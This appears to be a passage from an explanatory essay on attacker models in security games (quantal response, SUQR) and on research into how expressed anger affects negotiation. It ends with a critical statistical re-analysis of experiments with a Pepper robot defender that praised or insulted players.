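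λ does not seem to be a fixed trait of a person or a population. People drawn from the same pool can appear to choose almost at random with one set of payoffs and fairly well with another. So an experimenter who wants to attribute a change in λ to the defender's mood has to keep the payoffs and the coverage the same across moods.

### What attackers attend to

The mistake may have been in assuming that attackers judge gates by expected value, rather than in how the model handled noise. Yang and colleagues had already found a hint of this. They changed the model to make attackers more likely to choose the least guarded gate. The resulting plan did better than BRQR in two new sets of payoffs where the defender stood to lose a lot at that gate, but the two plans did not differ significantly in two others where she stood to lose little.

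Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, went further and dropped expected value altogether. In their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the attacker gives each gate a score

S = w₁x + w₂R − w₃P

where x is the coverage, R the reward and P the size of the penalty. The score then takes the place of λU in the quantal response formula. There is no separate λ, because doubling λ and halving all three weights would leave every prediction unchanged.

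The score adds coverage and payoffs, whereas an expected-value calculation multiplies them. An extra ten percentage points of coverage therefore deters an SUQR attacker equally at every gate, while it deters a calculating attacker more at gates with more at stake. Adding is the wrong way to calculate expected value, but Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use simple rules of this kind when they decide.

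They fitted the weights by maximum likelihood to the choices of 33 people in ten games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. These weights exaggerate the difference, because coverage runs only from 0 to 1 while rewards run up to 10, but coverage still matters most. An attacker would need about 2.7 extra points of reward to offset ten more percentage points of coverage.

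The new model, SUQR, predicted much better than plain quantal response. On 100 sets of payoffs, SUQR passed the test of fit in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for plain quantal response. The study as a whole involved 547 people and 11,102 games.

The better model also reversed the result against MATCH. Across 22 sets of payoffs, a plan based on SUQR did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in one. Nguyen and colleagues then improved MATCH by giving it the same scoring rule and a tuned β, after which the SUQR plan won five and lost three. In a bigger game with 24 gates and nine guards, the SUQR plan won eight and lost three with the old weights, and won 11 and lost one after they re-estimated the weights from the new game.

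Most of these players were online workers, and serious attackers might choose better, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts were somewhat more rational, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77 for online workers on the same payoffs, but still far from perfectly rational. The SUQR plan did better against them than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly better in 19. Its lead over MATCH shrank to six wins and three losses, though it was using weights learned from online workers. The experts' own weights were −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35.

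The table applies these numbers to the first plan in the three-gate example. It is only an illustration, because the weights come from games with eight gates.

| Attacker | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 0.76 | 50% | 34% | 16% | 2.09 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.83 |
| SUQR, online workers' weights | 29% | 43% | 28% | 1.87 |
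| SUQR, experts' weights | 41% | 35% | 24% | 1.96 |

With the online workers' weights, gate 2 attracts the most attackers, because gate 1 has twice the coverage and that puts people off more than it should. With the experts' weights, gate 1 attracts the most again. The difference between the two groups' weights is therefore enough to change which gate attracts the most attackers, and a defender's mood would matter a good deal if it could shift the weights by that much.

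### Past luck and the defender's losses

Later work added influences that a rational attacker would ignore, such as luck. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people played poachers setting snares in a park with 25 cells and nine rangers. The same people played five rounds over a couple of weeks. Of those who succeeded in one round, 75 per cent attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52 per cent of those who failed.

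The game drew new random positions for the rangers each time, so a lucky escape gave no information about the next draw. Some of the gap may still reflect sensible choices, because people who choose lightly guarded cells succeed more often and have good reason to choose such cells again.

Kar and colleagues also had trouble with plain SUQR. In their game, its weight on coverage came out positive, which would mean that poachers preferred areas with more rangers. They attributed this to how players perceived probabilities. Players treated low and medium coverage as lower than it was and high coverage as higher, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. Their model, SHARP, accounts for this and for players' past successes and failures. It outperformed the alternatives throughout, with the largest margin in the early rounds. In the second round on one map, the defender averaged −0.1 with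 SHARP and −5.26 with a version of SUQR that corrected only for the misperceived probabilities.

*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015) found the same reversed pattern in a game about stealing from metro stations. Of the ten models it compared, SUQR performed better than plain quantal response, and SUQR combined with a prospect-theory treatment of probability performed better still.

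Attackers who don't know the coverage can also misjudge it. In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011) studied players who saw only five past placements of the guards. Their model assumes that such players lean towards thinking that all gates have equal coverage. Under the first plan, an attacker whose estimate was halfway between equal coverage and the true coverage would put the coverage of gate 1 at 0.42 instead of 0.50, and would value the gate at 3.75 instead of 2.5. A taunt that distracted him from the placements he had seen might push his estimate further towards equal coverage.

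The most suggestive finding for mood is how much weight players gave the defender's payoffs. Cui and John compared nine models on data from three experiments with over 1,000 people. In two experiments, players gave the defender's rewards and penalties about as much weight as their own, and in the other, about a tenth as much. The plain expected-value model fitted worst in all three, and in the last experiment it did not best describe any of the 294 players.

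Cui and John had expected something like this because an emotional attacker may give up some of his own reward to hurt an enemy. A taunt could provoke him to do so. Suppose the defender's expected payoff under the first plan is −1 if he attacks gate 1 and −3 if he attacks gate 2 or 3. Gate 1 is worth half a point more to him than gate 2, but she loses two more points if he attacks gate 2. If the taunt makes each point of her loss worth more than a quarter of a point to him, he will switch to gate 2.

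The evidence for spite is mixed, however. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the defender's payoffs to SUQR, and the fit got slightly worse, at 44 per cent. The weights they estimated were the opposite of what spite predicts, since players were slightly less likely to choose a gate where the defender had more to lose. Attackers do seem to look at the defender's payoffs, at least when an experimenter puts them on the screen, but it is unclear whether they do so to hurt her.

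In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) saw no consensus on which of these models came closest to human behaviour. They proposed training a neural network on past attacks instead, and tested the idea on simulated attackers.

### Where mood can enter the formula

The researchers did not vary the defender's mood in any of these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues list "the interplay between emotion and cognition" among the reasons attackers fail to make the best choice, but their model has no term for it.

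*The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* proposes one, under the name "emotion-parameterized quantal response". Each gate gets a score based on its reward, its penalty and a third term, w₃E, where E is 1 if the robot defender is encouraging and 0 if it is discouraging. The difficulty is that the robot's mood is the same whichever gate the player is considering. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the parts of the scores that come from rewards and penalties, the probability of choosing gate 1 is

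q₁ = e^(s₁ + w₃E) / (e^(s₁ + w₃E) + e^(s₂ + w₃E) + e^(s₃ + w₃E)) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

The factor e^(w₃E) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The model makes the same predictions whatever the value of w₃, so w₃ cannot be estimated from any amount of data. The paper also suggests giving each mood its own term, but those terms would cancel too. And the scores leave out coverage, which had the largest weight in SUQR.

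The solution is to let mood multiply something that differs between gates. One could write λ as λ₀ + λ₁E, where λ₁ measures how much more carefully people choose when the defender is encouraging. The weight on coverage, reward or penalty could depend on E in the same way. One can estimate all of these by maximum likelihood from the choices of players who faced different moods.

A simple added term would still affect the attacker's choices in two situations. The first is when the defender's emotion is about one gate in particular, so that E differs between gates. The second is when the attacker may choose not to attack, which the standard game does not allow. A mood that makes attacking less appealing in general can then lead more people to walk away, though it would leave the relative popularity of the gates unchanged.

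Changes in noise and changes in weights are easy to confuse. The frightened attacker counts every penalty 50 per cent more, so gate 2 is worth the most to him, but his λ is still 0.76. He chooses the three gates about 35, 42 and 24 per cent of the time. An experimenter who fits plain quantal response to the posted payoffs will get a λ of about 0.28 and wrongly conclude that fear has made the attacker less sensitive to payoffs.

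We can tell the two apart by looking at the choices. Noise moves each gate's share towards a third but doesn't change their ranking, so gate 1 remains the most popular at any λ above zero. Here gate 2 is more popular than gate 1, which noise alone cannot explain. An experiment on mood should therefore report which gates people chose as well as the fitted λ.

The two explanations also differ when every gate has the same expected value for the attacker, as under the defender's best plan. A quantal response attacker then picks each gate a third of the time, whatever his λ. With either the online workers' or the experts' weights, about 72 per cent of SUQR attackers would go to gate 3, which has the least coverage. Any mood that changed how much they cared about coverage would change that figure.

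### When a confused attacker costs the defender more

In a zero-sum game, a defender gains when the attacker chooses less well, because his average payoff can only fall as λ falls, and his loss is her gain. The gain is modest, though. Under the first plan, reducing λ from 0.76 to 0 would save her 0.26 points, while switching to the plan that makes the gates equal would save her 0.58, whatever state he was in.

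In other games, the defender can lose by taunting the attacker. In the earlier example, her expected payoffs are −1 at gate 1 and −3 at gates 2 and 3. A perfectly rational attacker goes to gate 1, so she gets −1. If λ is 0.76, he goes there only half the time and she averages about −2.00. If she then taunts him until he picks at random, she averages −2.33. The attacker also does worse, as his average falls from 2.09 to 1.83.

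In general, as λ rises, the share of attackers going to gate i grows at the rate qᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū), where Ū is the attacker's average payoff. The defender's average payoff therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between his payoffs and hers, with each gate weighted by how often he chooses it. If she loses least at the gates he likes best, the covariance is positive and she wants him to choose carefully.

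A defender who has planned for a perfectly rational attacker is often in this position, because such a plan works by making him prefer the gate that suits her. For example, she may keep something at gate 3 that only she values, and break the tie by taking a little coverage away from gate 1. Against a perfectly rational attacker, she loses only about 0.44. But at a λ of 0.76, he chooses gate 1 only 36 per cent of the time despite its slight advantage. He chooses gate 3 almost as often, and her average loss is about 6.

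This defender would do better against a calm, attentive attacker, and if kind words had that effect she should use them. She would also benefit from a wider gap between the attacker's payoffs at the gates, which MATCH is designed to create. Her plan fails MATCH's test badly when β is 1, because an attacker who chooses gate 3 instead of gate 1 loses less than a fifth of a point but reduces her payoff by about 17 points.

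## The view that emotion is read as information or as a threat

An attacker who is calm and choosing well can still change his plans when the defender shows anger. He may take her anger as evidence of something he can't see, such as how well she has guarded a gate or whether she will come after him later.

### Reading an emotion backwards

Psychologists generally hold that an emotion follows from an appraisal, which is a judgement about how an event affects what a person cares about. A buyer who gets angry at a price has judged it to be far above what she wants to pay. Someone watching her can work back from her anger to that judgement, and then infer what she will probably do next. Researchers call this reverse appraisal.

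The idea appears, though not under that name, in the Dutch psychologist Gerben van Kleef's work on negotiation. Van Kleef (2004) argues in *Emotion in social conflict* that people feel emotions only in response to events that matter to them, so others can infer from those emotions what they value and how willing they are to settle. An angry negotiator seems hard to satisfy, while a happy one seems content with the current offer, which gives the other side little reason to offer her more.

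Van Kleef later developed this into a general theory called "emotions as social information", or EASI, in which an emotional display affects observers in two ways. They draw inferences from it, and they have feelings in response. These can conflict, as when someone infers that an angry opponent won't compromise, which is a reason to concede, but resents the anger too much to want to. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) summarise the possible responses to anger as "moving away" (leaving), "moving toward" (conceding) and "moving against" (retaliating). Which one people choose depends on how competitive the situation is and whether they think the anger is appropriate.

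### Anger as a commitment

Anger may also solve a problem with threats. Suppose a defender promises to hunt down anyone who robs gate 1. After a robbery, the hunt would take time and money and might recover nothing, so a defender who thinks only of her payoffs will let the robber go. The robber can work this out in advance, so he ignores the threat.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people can gain by limiting their own freedom. A general who burns the bridges behind his army convinces the enemy that he won't retreat. Rage could make a defender's threat believable in the same way. If she would be too furious to consider whether hunting the robber down was worth it, she really would do it. If he can see this, he stays away and she never has to hunt him.

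Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace the history of the theory that emotions make threats and promises credible. Jack Hirshleifer set out the idea in his 1987 chapter *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Robert Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) argued that natural selection shaped rage, love and sympathy to commit people to their threats and promises. More recently, *Credible Threats* (2025) presents a theory in which spoken threats act through both beliefs and emotions, and can have large effects where standard analysis predicts none.

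The theory requires angry people to be willing to pay to punish others. The usual test is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. About 60 to 70 per cent of responders reject unfair offers. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* describes a version in which responders who rejected an offer got nothing but the proposer still kept their share. Between 30 and 40 per cent still rejected unfair offers, and the rate was similar when the proposer would never find out. Those who rejected offers privately gave up money without punishing the proposer or sending a message, which makes little sense as a tactic but fits the idea that anger commits people to act against their own interests.

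Other people must also be able to predict the anger. *Predictably Angry* tested this by photographing responders before they knew which game they would play. Observers then looked at pairs of photos. In each pair, one person had later rejected a low offer and the other had accepted one. Observers picked out the rejecter more often than chance, especially when that person had become angry at the offer. So faces carry some information about who will retaliate, though an attacker would want more accurate predictions before relying on them.

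Finally, calm people must find anger hard to imitate, or they would all use it. The evidence on that is much less tidy.

### What angry negotiators gain

*The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), by Van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead, describes three experiments that tested whether anger helps a negotiator. In the first, 128 Amsterdam students sold a consignment of mobile phones over a computer network to a buyer they believed was another student. The buyer was a program that made the same offers to everyone. They bargained over the price, the warranty and the service contract, and the seller could earn up to 760 points.

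Three times in six rounds, the seller saw a note about the buyer's next offer. The notes contained an angry remark ("this offer makes me really angry"), a happy one or no emotion. The experimenters told sellers that the buyer didn't know they could read the notes, so that sellers would take the emotion as genuine.

| Buyer's notes | Seller's average demand | Points conceded between first and last round |
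|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 |
| No emotion | 540 | 173 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 |

Sellers also caught some of the buyer's mood, reporting more anger themselves when the buyer was angry. If that anger had driven their choices, they should have bargained harder. They conceded more instead, so inference seems to have influenced them more than contagion did.

The second experiment, with 103 students, measured what sellers inferred about the buyer's limit and varied whether the buyer conceded a little, a moderate amount or a lot. When the buyer conceded little, sellers gave up 240 points to an angry buyer and 73 to a happy one. They also thought the angry buyer's limit was tougher (8.98 against 7.17 on a 15-point scale), and this belief accounted for part of the difference in what they conceded. When the buyer conceded a lot, sellers gave up 208 and 166 points, which was no longer a significant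 difference, and they judged the two buyers' limits to be about the same. They had less need to work out the buyer's limit when the buyer was already making large concessions.

The third experiment is the most relevant to a defender who expresses a mood on purpose. Its 77 students saw the buyer's private notes, as before, but also received messages that the buyer knowingly sent them. When the messages were pleasant, sellers demanded 465 points from a buyer who was privately angry and 541 from one who was privately happy. When the messages were angry, they demanded 532 and 522 points respectively, which was not a significant difference.

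Sellers therefore gave the best deal to the buyer who was angry in private and polite in public. On average across the private notes, they demanded about 527 points after angry messages and 503 after pleasant ones, so the buyer gained nothing by sending anger. Van Kleef's explanation is that angry messages aimed at the sellers frightened them, and frightened people take in less other information. Sellers who got angry messages did report more fear, and statistical tests supported this explanation. Sellers might also have dismissed the angry messages as a ploy when the private notes were happy, but van Kleef points out that this can't explain why they conceded less to a buyer who was angry both in private and in public than to one who was angry only in private.

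The basic finding about anger has held up. A meta-analysis of 64 published and unpublished studies from three decades found that negotiators generally get larger concessions by expressing negative emotions, though the other side trusts them less. The other side conceded more partly because of what it inferred about the negotiator's limits and toughness, and partly because of its own feelings. INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the results, *How happiness, anger and anxiety can help you negotiate*, adds that powerful negotiators are less likely to give way to an angry opponent who has little power.

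### When anger backfires

An observer can believe that an angry person is tough and still decide not to give way. Van Dijk, van Kleef and colleagues showed this in *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining* (2008), using three ultimatum games in which Leiden students proposed how to divide 100 chips.

Before proposing anything, each student answered six general questions about bargaining. The recipient then supposedly read the answers and typed a reaction, either angry or happy, without knowing that the student would see it. Because the anger had nothing to do with the offer, it is closer to a defender's general mood than the anger in the phone negotiations, where the buyer was reacting to a price.

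In the first experiment, 114 participants offered angry recipients an average of 57.7 chips and happy ones 53.7, and they expected angry recipients to insist on more. They seem to have taken anger about one thing as a sign that the recipient would be tough about another.

In the second experiment, 106 participants could send a message about what the chips were worth to them before making an offer. Each chip was worth ten cents to the participant and five to the recipient. When the recipient didn't know this, 17 of 26 participants lied to an angry recipient by claiming that chips were worth only five cents to them, and 9 of 26 lied to a happy one. Participants then offered the angry recipient fewer chips. They took the anger as a sign that an honest low offer might fail, so they lied to make a low offer look fair.

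The third experiment reduced what some of its 103 participants had to lose. For them, a rejection only reduced the proposed split by 10 per cent, while for the others it left both players with nothing, as usual. Participants still thought that angry recipients had higher limits, but those with little to lose offered angry recipients fewer chips than happy ones, even though they knew the recipient might well refuse. The phone sellers' own anger had made no visible difference to their choices, but here participants' anger explained the low offers, because they could act on it without losing much.

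Some studies found that anger brings cooperation, while others found the opposite. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) concluded that the effect also depends on whether negotiators are angry at the offer or at the person who made it. Anger at an offer gives the other side an idea of what a better offer would be, while anger at a person is mostly an insult. A defender's taunt is much more like anger at a person.

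People who yield to an angry opponent may also take revenge later. In *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef found that negotiators with as much power as their angry opponents made concessions openly, then secretly sabotaged those opponents because they felt mistreated. An experimenter who recorded only the concessions would have missed the sabotage. In a security game, an attacker might avoid the gate that the defender seems angriest about, then attack whichever other gate would hurt her most.

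The Psychologist describes two experiments by Gert-Jan Lelieveld and colleagues in which disappointment brought more generous offers when it made people feel guilty, whereas the effect of anger didn't depend on guilt. A defender's disappointment probably won't make an attacker feel much guilt. Inconsistent emotions may help her more. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*, people conceded more to opponents whose emotions were inconsistent than to those who were consistently angry, because the inconsistency made them feel less in control.

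### Faces and doubtful claims

If a display of emotion makes a threat more believable, it should matter most when the threat is hard to believe. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), by Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker, tested this with an online ultimatum game. The study had 870 participants, and the sum to divide was one dollar, according to PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible*.

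Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand from the responder and watched a short film of her, played by an actress with either an angry or a neutral expression. Some demands were for half of the money, which was easy to believe because people often do turn down less than half. Others were for 70 per cent, which is much harder to believe because the responder would have to give up 50 or 60 cents to carry out the threat. Proposers who saw the angry face offered more in response to the 70 per cent demand, but not the 50 per cent demand.

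The result fits the commitment theory, though the second half of it could have another explanation. Many people offer an equal split without any threat, so anger may have had little room to raise offers. Two other experiments that Reed and DeScioli describe are easier to interpret because they changed what the observer knew.

In one experiment, two players had each caught 90 fish, worth a cent each, and either could lose the catch in a storm. The player who got home safely received a message from the other saying that all her fish were gone, along with a film of her face. He could send her up to 30 of his own. Players sent about 17 fish if she looked sad and 11 if her expression was neutral. In another version, the experimenter confirmed that she had lost her catch, and her expression made no difference. If sadness had only made players feel sorry for her, it should have affected how many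 fish they sent in both versions.

The other experiment was about fear. A scout reported which direction a band of warriors was coming from, and players knew there was a 75 per cent chance that the scout was a traitor who would lie. The share of players who believed the report was 25 per cent when the scout's face was neutral and 39 per cent when it was frightened. Fear didn't make players more gullible in general, because a merchant who said there was no stolen gold in his cart was not significantly more believable when he looked frightened than when he looked calm (27 against 22 per cent). But because three in four scouts were lying and an actress played all of them, the best policy was never to believe the report, and the frightened face led some players to choose badly.

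The evidence on smiles is weaker. Reed and DeScioli report that players who smiled more before a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, were more likely to cooperate. Their partners were not significantly more likely to cooperate, although some other studies have found this effect.

### What an attacker could infer

Together, the experiments suggest that a display of emotion changes people's choices when it gives them new information, they believe it, and they have something to lose by ignoring it. Once the storm was confirmed, the display gave them no new information, and the 10 per cent penalty left them little to lose by ignoring it.

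An attacker who sees all the coverage and payoffs on a screen has almost nothing to infer from the defender's mood. She isn't bargaining with him, so it doesn't matter how tough she is. Unless her mood reveals where the guard currently is, this view makes the same prediction as the view that mood is empty talk.

He has more to learn if the coverage is hidden. In the three-gate example, suppose he knows that gate 2 is worth 2 points to him, but thinks that the coverage at gate 1 is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. That averages 0.5, so gate 1 is worth 2.5 and he plans to go there. Then the defender speaks, and she sounds very sure of herself. He thinks that 60 per cent of defenders with strong coverage would sound like that, and 40 per cent of those with weak coverage. The chance that gate 1 has strong coverage is now 60 per cent, which raises his estimate of its coverage to

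0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

At that coverage he prefers gate 2, so even a slight link between confidence and coverage can change his choice.

Anger is harder to read, since it could come from confidence or from panic. If the attacker doesn't know the rewards, he might take the defender's fury at his approach to gate 1 as a sign that something behind it is worth stealing, and become more eager to attack.

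Anger has a clearer meaning if the defender can choose to retaliate, which the standard game doesn't allow. Suppose she can hunt the attacker down after a strike, at some loss to herself, which would take another 5 points from him. Let p be his estimate of the chance that she will do it. If she would retaliate only for a strike at gate 1, that gate is worth 2.5 − 5p to him under the first plan, and he prefers gate 2 as soon as p exceeds 0.1. A display of anger would therefore move him to gate 2 if it persuaded him that there was even a one in eight chance of retaliation.

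If she would retaliate whichever gate he chose, the value of attacking each gate falls by the same 5p, so her anger matters only if he is free to stay at home. If staying at home is worth zero, he would stay there once p exceeded 0.5. An experiment that forces every player to attack can't detect this kind of deterrence.

Attackers with little to lose may do the opposite of what the defender wants, as Van Dijk's participants did when rejecting an offer had little consequence for them. An attacker choosing between gates with equal payoffs is in the same position if the defender can't retaliate, because he loses nothing by acting out of spite.

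### Faked anger

If anger helps people get their way, they have a reason to fake it, and many do. In *Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions*, Andrade and Ho (2009) ran three experiments using games in which players divided real money. Players reported more anger when they knew that a proposer would see how angry they were before making an offer. According to ScienceBlog's *Consumer anger pays off*, the tactic can work but can also backfire. In three later experiments, van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues (2018) found that bargainers often adjusted how much anger or disappointment they communicated.

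Faking could ruin anger as a signal. Suppose that 20 defenders in 100 would retaliate, and that all 20 look angry. If none of the other 80 ever looked angry, an angry face would mean certain retaliation. If a quarter of the 80 learned to fake anger, 20 angry faces would be real and 20 false, and the chance of retaliation after an angry face would fall to 50 per cent, the point at which the attacker no longer has a reason to refrain from attacking. If all 80 faked it, the chance would be 20 per cent, which is what the attacker would have assumed without seeing a face.

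As long as anger deters some attackers and faking it carries no penalty, every calm defender gains by faking it, so nothing keeps the share who fake at a quarter. Faking also hurts the defenders who really would retaliate, because attackers can't tell them from the rest. No defender can safely stop faking, because attackers would take a calm face as proof that she won't retaliate.

Between people, faking an emotion does have drawbacks. Psychologists distinguish surface acting, which is displaying an emotion without feeling it, from deep acting, which is making oneself feel the emotion. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* cites several studies in which people could reliably identify inauthentic displays.

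*The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), by Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and van Kleef, found that people react badly to faked anger when they notice it. In a face-to-face negotiation, people made higher demands of an opponent who faked anger than of one who showed no emotion, because they trusted him less. In a second experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, people who watched videos of someone trying to buy a car asked the lowest price of the buyer who really felt angry, a higher price of the unemotional buyer, and the highest price of the buyer who faked anger.

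*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* describes four studies in which feigned anger brought little immediate benefit and did considerable, lasting harm to later dealings. It also notes that the results in favour of feigning anger came from experiments in which a computer program or an actor conveyed the emotion.

That criticism applies to much of the evidence for this view. Nobody felt the anger in van Kleef's notes, and the angry responder in Reed's films was acting on instructions. These displays worked because observers had reason to believe them or couldn't easily check. So an attacker who can't spot a fake, and who gets fewer clues from a typed message than from a face, will probably respond to it much as he would to real emotion, at least the first time.

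These experiments don't measure how quickly people stop believing expressed anger. Most participants took part in a single negotiation or made a single offer, so they had no chance to learn how often anger was a bluff. Some signals that require no sacrifice do remain effective between strangers. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, note that people who have broken someone's trust often win it back with such promises and apologies.

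Threats may also lose their force slowly, because an attacker discovers that the defender was bluffing only if he strikes and she does nothing. If her anger keeps him away, he never learns whether she meant it and has no reason to doubt her the next time.

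## The experiments with a talking robot defender

Two experiments at Carnegie Mellon University directly tested whether a defender's mood changes how people play a security game. Both used an eight-gate version of "The Guards and the Treasure", with Pepper, a humanoid robot, as the defender. Pepper made encouraging remarks to some players and discouraging remarks to others.

### Two players in 2018

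*The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* describes a pilot study with one player in each condition. Over 35 rounds, the discouraged player had a λ of 0.128 and the encouraged player had one of practically zero, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

Neither person played well. Under the first plan in the three-gate example, someone with a λ of 0.128 would choose the best gate 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for someone choosing at random. The researchers did not allow λ to be negative, so a λ of practically zero means only that the encouraged player's gates were worth no more on average than randomly chosen ones. A person who thought hard but avoided well-guarded gates, as many players of this game do, could easily get that result.

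With one person in each condition, an effect of mood can't be distinguished from an ordinary difference between the two people. The researchers wrote that they could not yet draw any conclusions and that the result might be an anomaly.

### Forty players in 2019

Roth and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 40 people from the local community, whose average age was 27. Each person played two practice rounds against a computer, then sat across a table from Pepper, with a tablet between them, and played 35 rounds. Pepper encouraged 20 of them and discouraged the other 20.

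As in the original game, players saw the coverage, reward and penalty at every gate before picking one. They didn't find out whether the gate they picked was guarded until all the rounds were over. Everyone received the same pay, however well they played.

The researchers wrote Pepper's remarks as sentences with blanks, which a simple language model filled in. The model had learned from film scripts which words tend to appear next to each other, and it favoured words that a dictionary of emotional language rated as positive or negative, depending on the condition. An encouraged player might hear that he was a "great player" who considered his moves in a "practiced" manner, while a discouraged player would hear that he was a "terrible player" and that his manner was "bizarre". The script was ready before the session began, so the player's actions could not affect it.

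Most of these sentences are about the player or the game, and none of the published examples describes how Pepper feels. Strictly speaking, the experiment compared praise with insults. But players still inferred a mood from the remarks, rating the encouraging robot as much more cheerful and optimistic, and the discouraging one as unhappier and more agitated.

Players whom Pepper encouraged liked the activity more and felt happier afterwards than the other players, though the difference in happiness was only just significant (p = 0.037) and was one of many the researchers tested. The two groups did not differ in how excited or in control they felt.

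The effects on play were much weaker. The encouraged group had a λ of 0.58 and the discouraged group a λ of 0.51. Fifteen of the 20 encouraged players finished with more points than the robot, compared with 16 of the 20 discouraged players. That difference was not significant. Roth and colleagues also fitted SUQR, the model in which players weigh coverage, reward and penalty separately, and found that the robot's tone did not affect how players prioritised the three.

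From the two values of λ, they concluded that a discouraging robot "causes a human to play a game less rationally".

### What the remarks could tell a player

Pepper's remarks contained no information about the gates, because they came from a script unrelated to where the guards were. The players could already see the probability of a guard at each gate, and Pepper couldn't retaliate. So a player who treats emotion as information or as a threat had almost nothing to respond to, and a player who ignores empty talk had no reason to respond at all. If the two groups really did choose differently, this would be good evidence that mood affects how well an attacker chooses.

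Withholding the results also meant that luck in one round couldn't affect the choices Roth's players made in the next, because they didn't know when they had succeeded. In Kar and colleagues' poaching game, players who had succeeded in one round tended to attack a similar place in the next.

But withholding the results made Pepper's comments the only feedback players had on their performance, and players didn't know that the comments were meaningless as feedback. Someone who hears that his playing has become "confused" may abandon a good rule for choosing gates, and his λ could fall even if his mood stayed the same. One discouraged player said in an interview that Pepper "kept making me doubt myself", which could describe a bad mood or a reasonable response to criticism.

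The fixed pay makes the result harder to apply to real attackers. Players distracted by Pepper lost points but no money, and people with more at stake might have concentrated harder.

### How large the gap is

The table converts the fitted values into choices under the first plan in the three-gate example. As before, it is only an illustration.

| Fitted model | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Average points |
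|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, encouraged (λ = 0.58) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 2.04 |
| Quantal response, discouraged (λ = 0.51) | 45% | 35% | 21% | 2.02 |
| SUQR, encouraged players' weights | 22% | 47% | 31% | 1.79 |
| SUQR, discouraged players' weights | 19% | 45% | 36% | 1.73 |

Under the plain quantal response model, an encouraged attacker chooses the best gate 46 per cent of the time and a discouraged one 45 per cent, a difference of about half a choice over 35 rounds. In a zero-sum game, discouraging the attacker would reduce the defender's loss by about 0.02 points per round, while placing the guards according to the best plan would reduce it by about 0.53.

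SUQR predicts that attackers will choose gate 2 most often, as it did with the online workers' weights. The robot's tone makes little difference in either model and doesn't change the ranking of the gates.

The same gap in λ would matter more in some other games. If one of eight gates were worth five points more than each of the others, players with a λ of 0.58 would choose it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for players with a λ of 0.51. It is hard to know how close the experiment came to this, because Roth and colleagues write that the robot played an optimal strategy in every game but don't say what kind of attacker it was optimal against. If they assumed a perfectly rational attacker, the most attractive gates in each round would have been equally good. Choices between those gates would not help estimate λ, so the estimates would depend entirely on how often players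 chose a worse gate.

### Whether chance could explain it

Roth and colleagues report no significance test or confidence interval for the difference in λ. They estimated each λ by pooling all 700 choices in a condition, from 20 people who each played 35 rounds.

If those choices were independent, the standard error of each estimate would be

1/√(nV)

where n is the number of choices and V is the variance in value among the gates that people choose. In the three-gate example V is about 0.31, so each λ would have a standard error of about 0.07 and the gap between them a standard error of about 0.10. The gap itself is only 0.08. Gates that differ more in value would give a more precise estimate, and the payoffs in the real game ranged from 1 to 10, so this calculation doesn't settle the matter.

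The choices were not independent, however. A person who weighs risks badly is likely to do so in all 35 rounds, and a few such people in one group could produce a gap that has nothing to do with the robot. Roth and colleagues' own data suggest that this is a serious problem. Some participants came back for another 35 rounds with Pepper's tone reversed. There were about ten of them, judging by the degrees of freedom in one of the statistical tests.

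| Order | λ in first session | λ in second session |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged, then discouraged | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Discouraged, then encouraged | 0.39 | 0.49 |

In their first session, the discouraged members of this subgroup played more rationally than the encouraged ones, which is the opposite of the main result. The same people also did better in the second session, when Pepper's tone had switched, so they were probably just better at the game.

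Both orders also show an improvement in the second session, presumably from practice. We can separate practice from mood by assuming that practice adds the same amount to everyone's λ and that encouragement adds a fixed amount e compared with discouragement. Using the unrounded values, λ rose by 0.076 when players went from encouragement to discouragement, and by 0.096 when they went the other way:

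practice − e = 0.076 and practice + e = 0.096

So practice raised λ by about 0.086 and encouragement raised it by about 0.010. Even the direction of encouragement's effect is doubtful, because it depends on measuring improvement in absolute terms. In percentage terms, the average player who started with encouragement improved by 28 per cent and the average player who started with discouragement by 21 per cent, which would make discouragement slightly better for a player. Roth and colleagues suggest that the players who started with encouragement improved more because they were still benefiting from the encouragement from their first session. But those players also had more room to improve, since they started from a lower λ.

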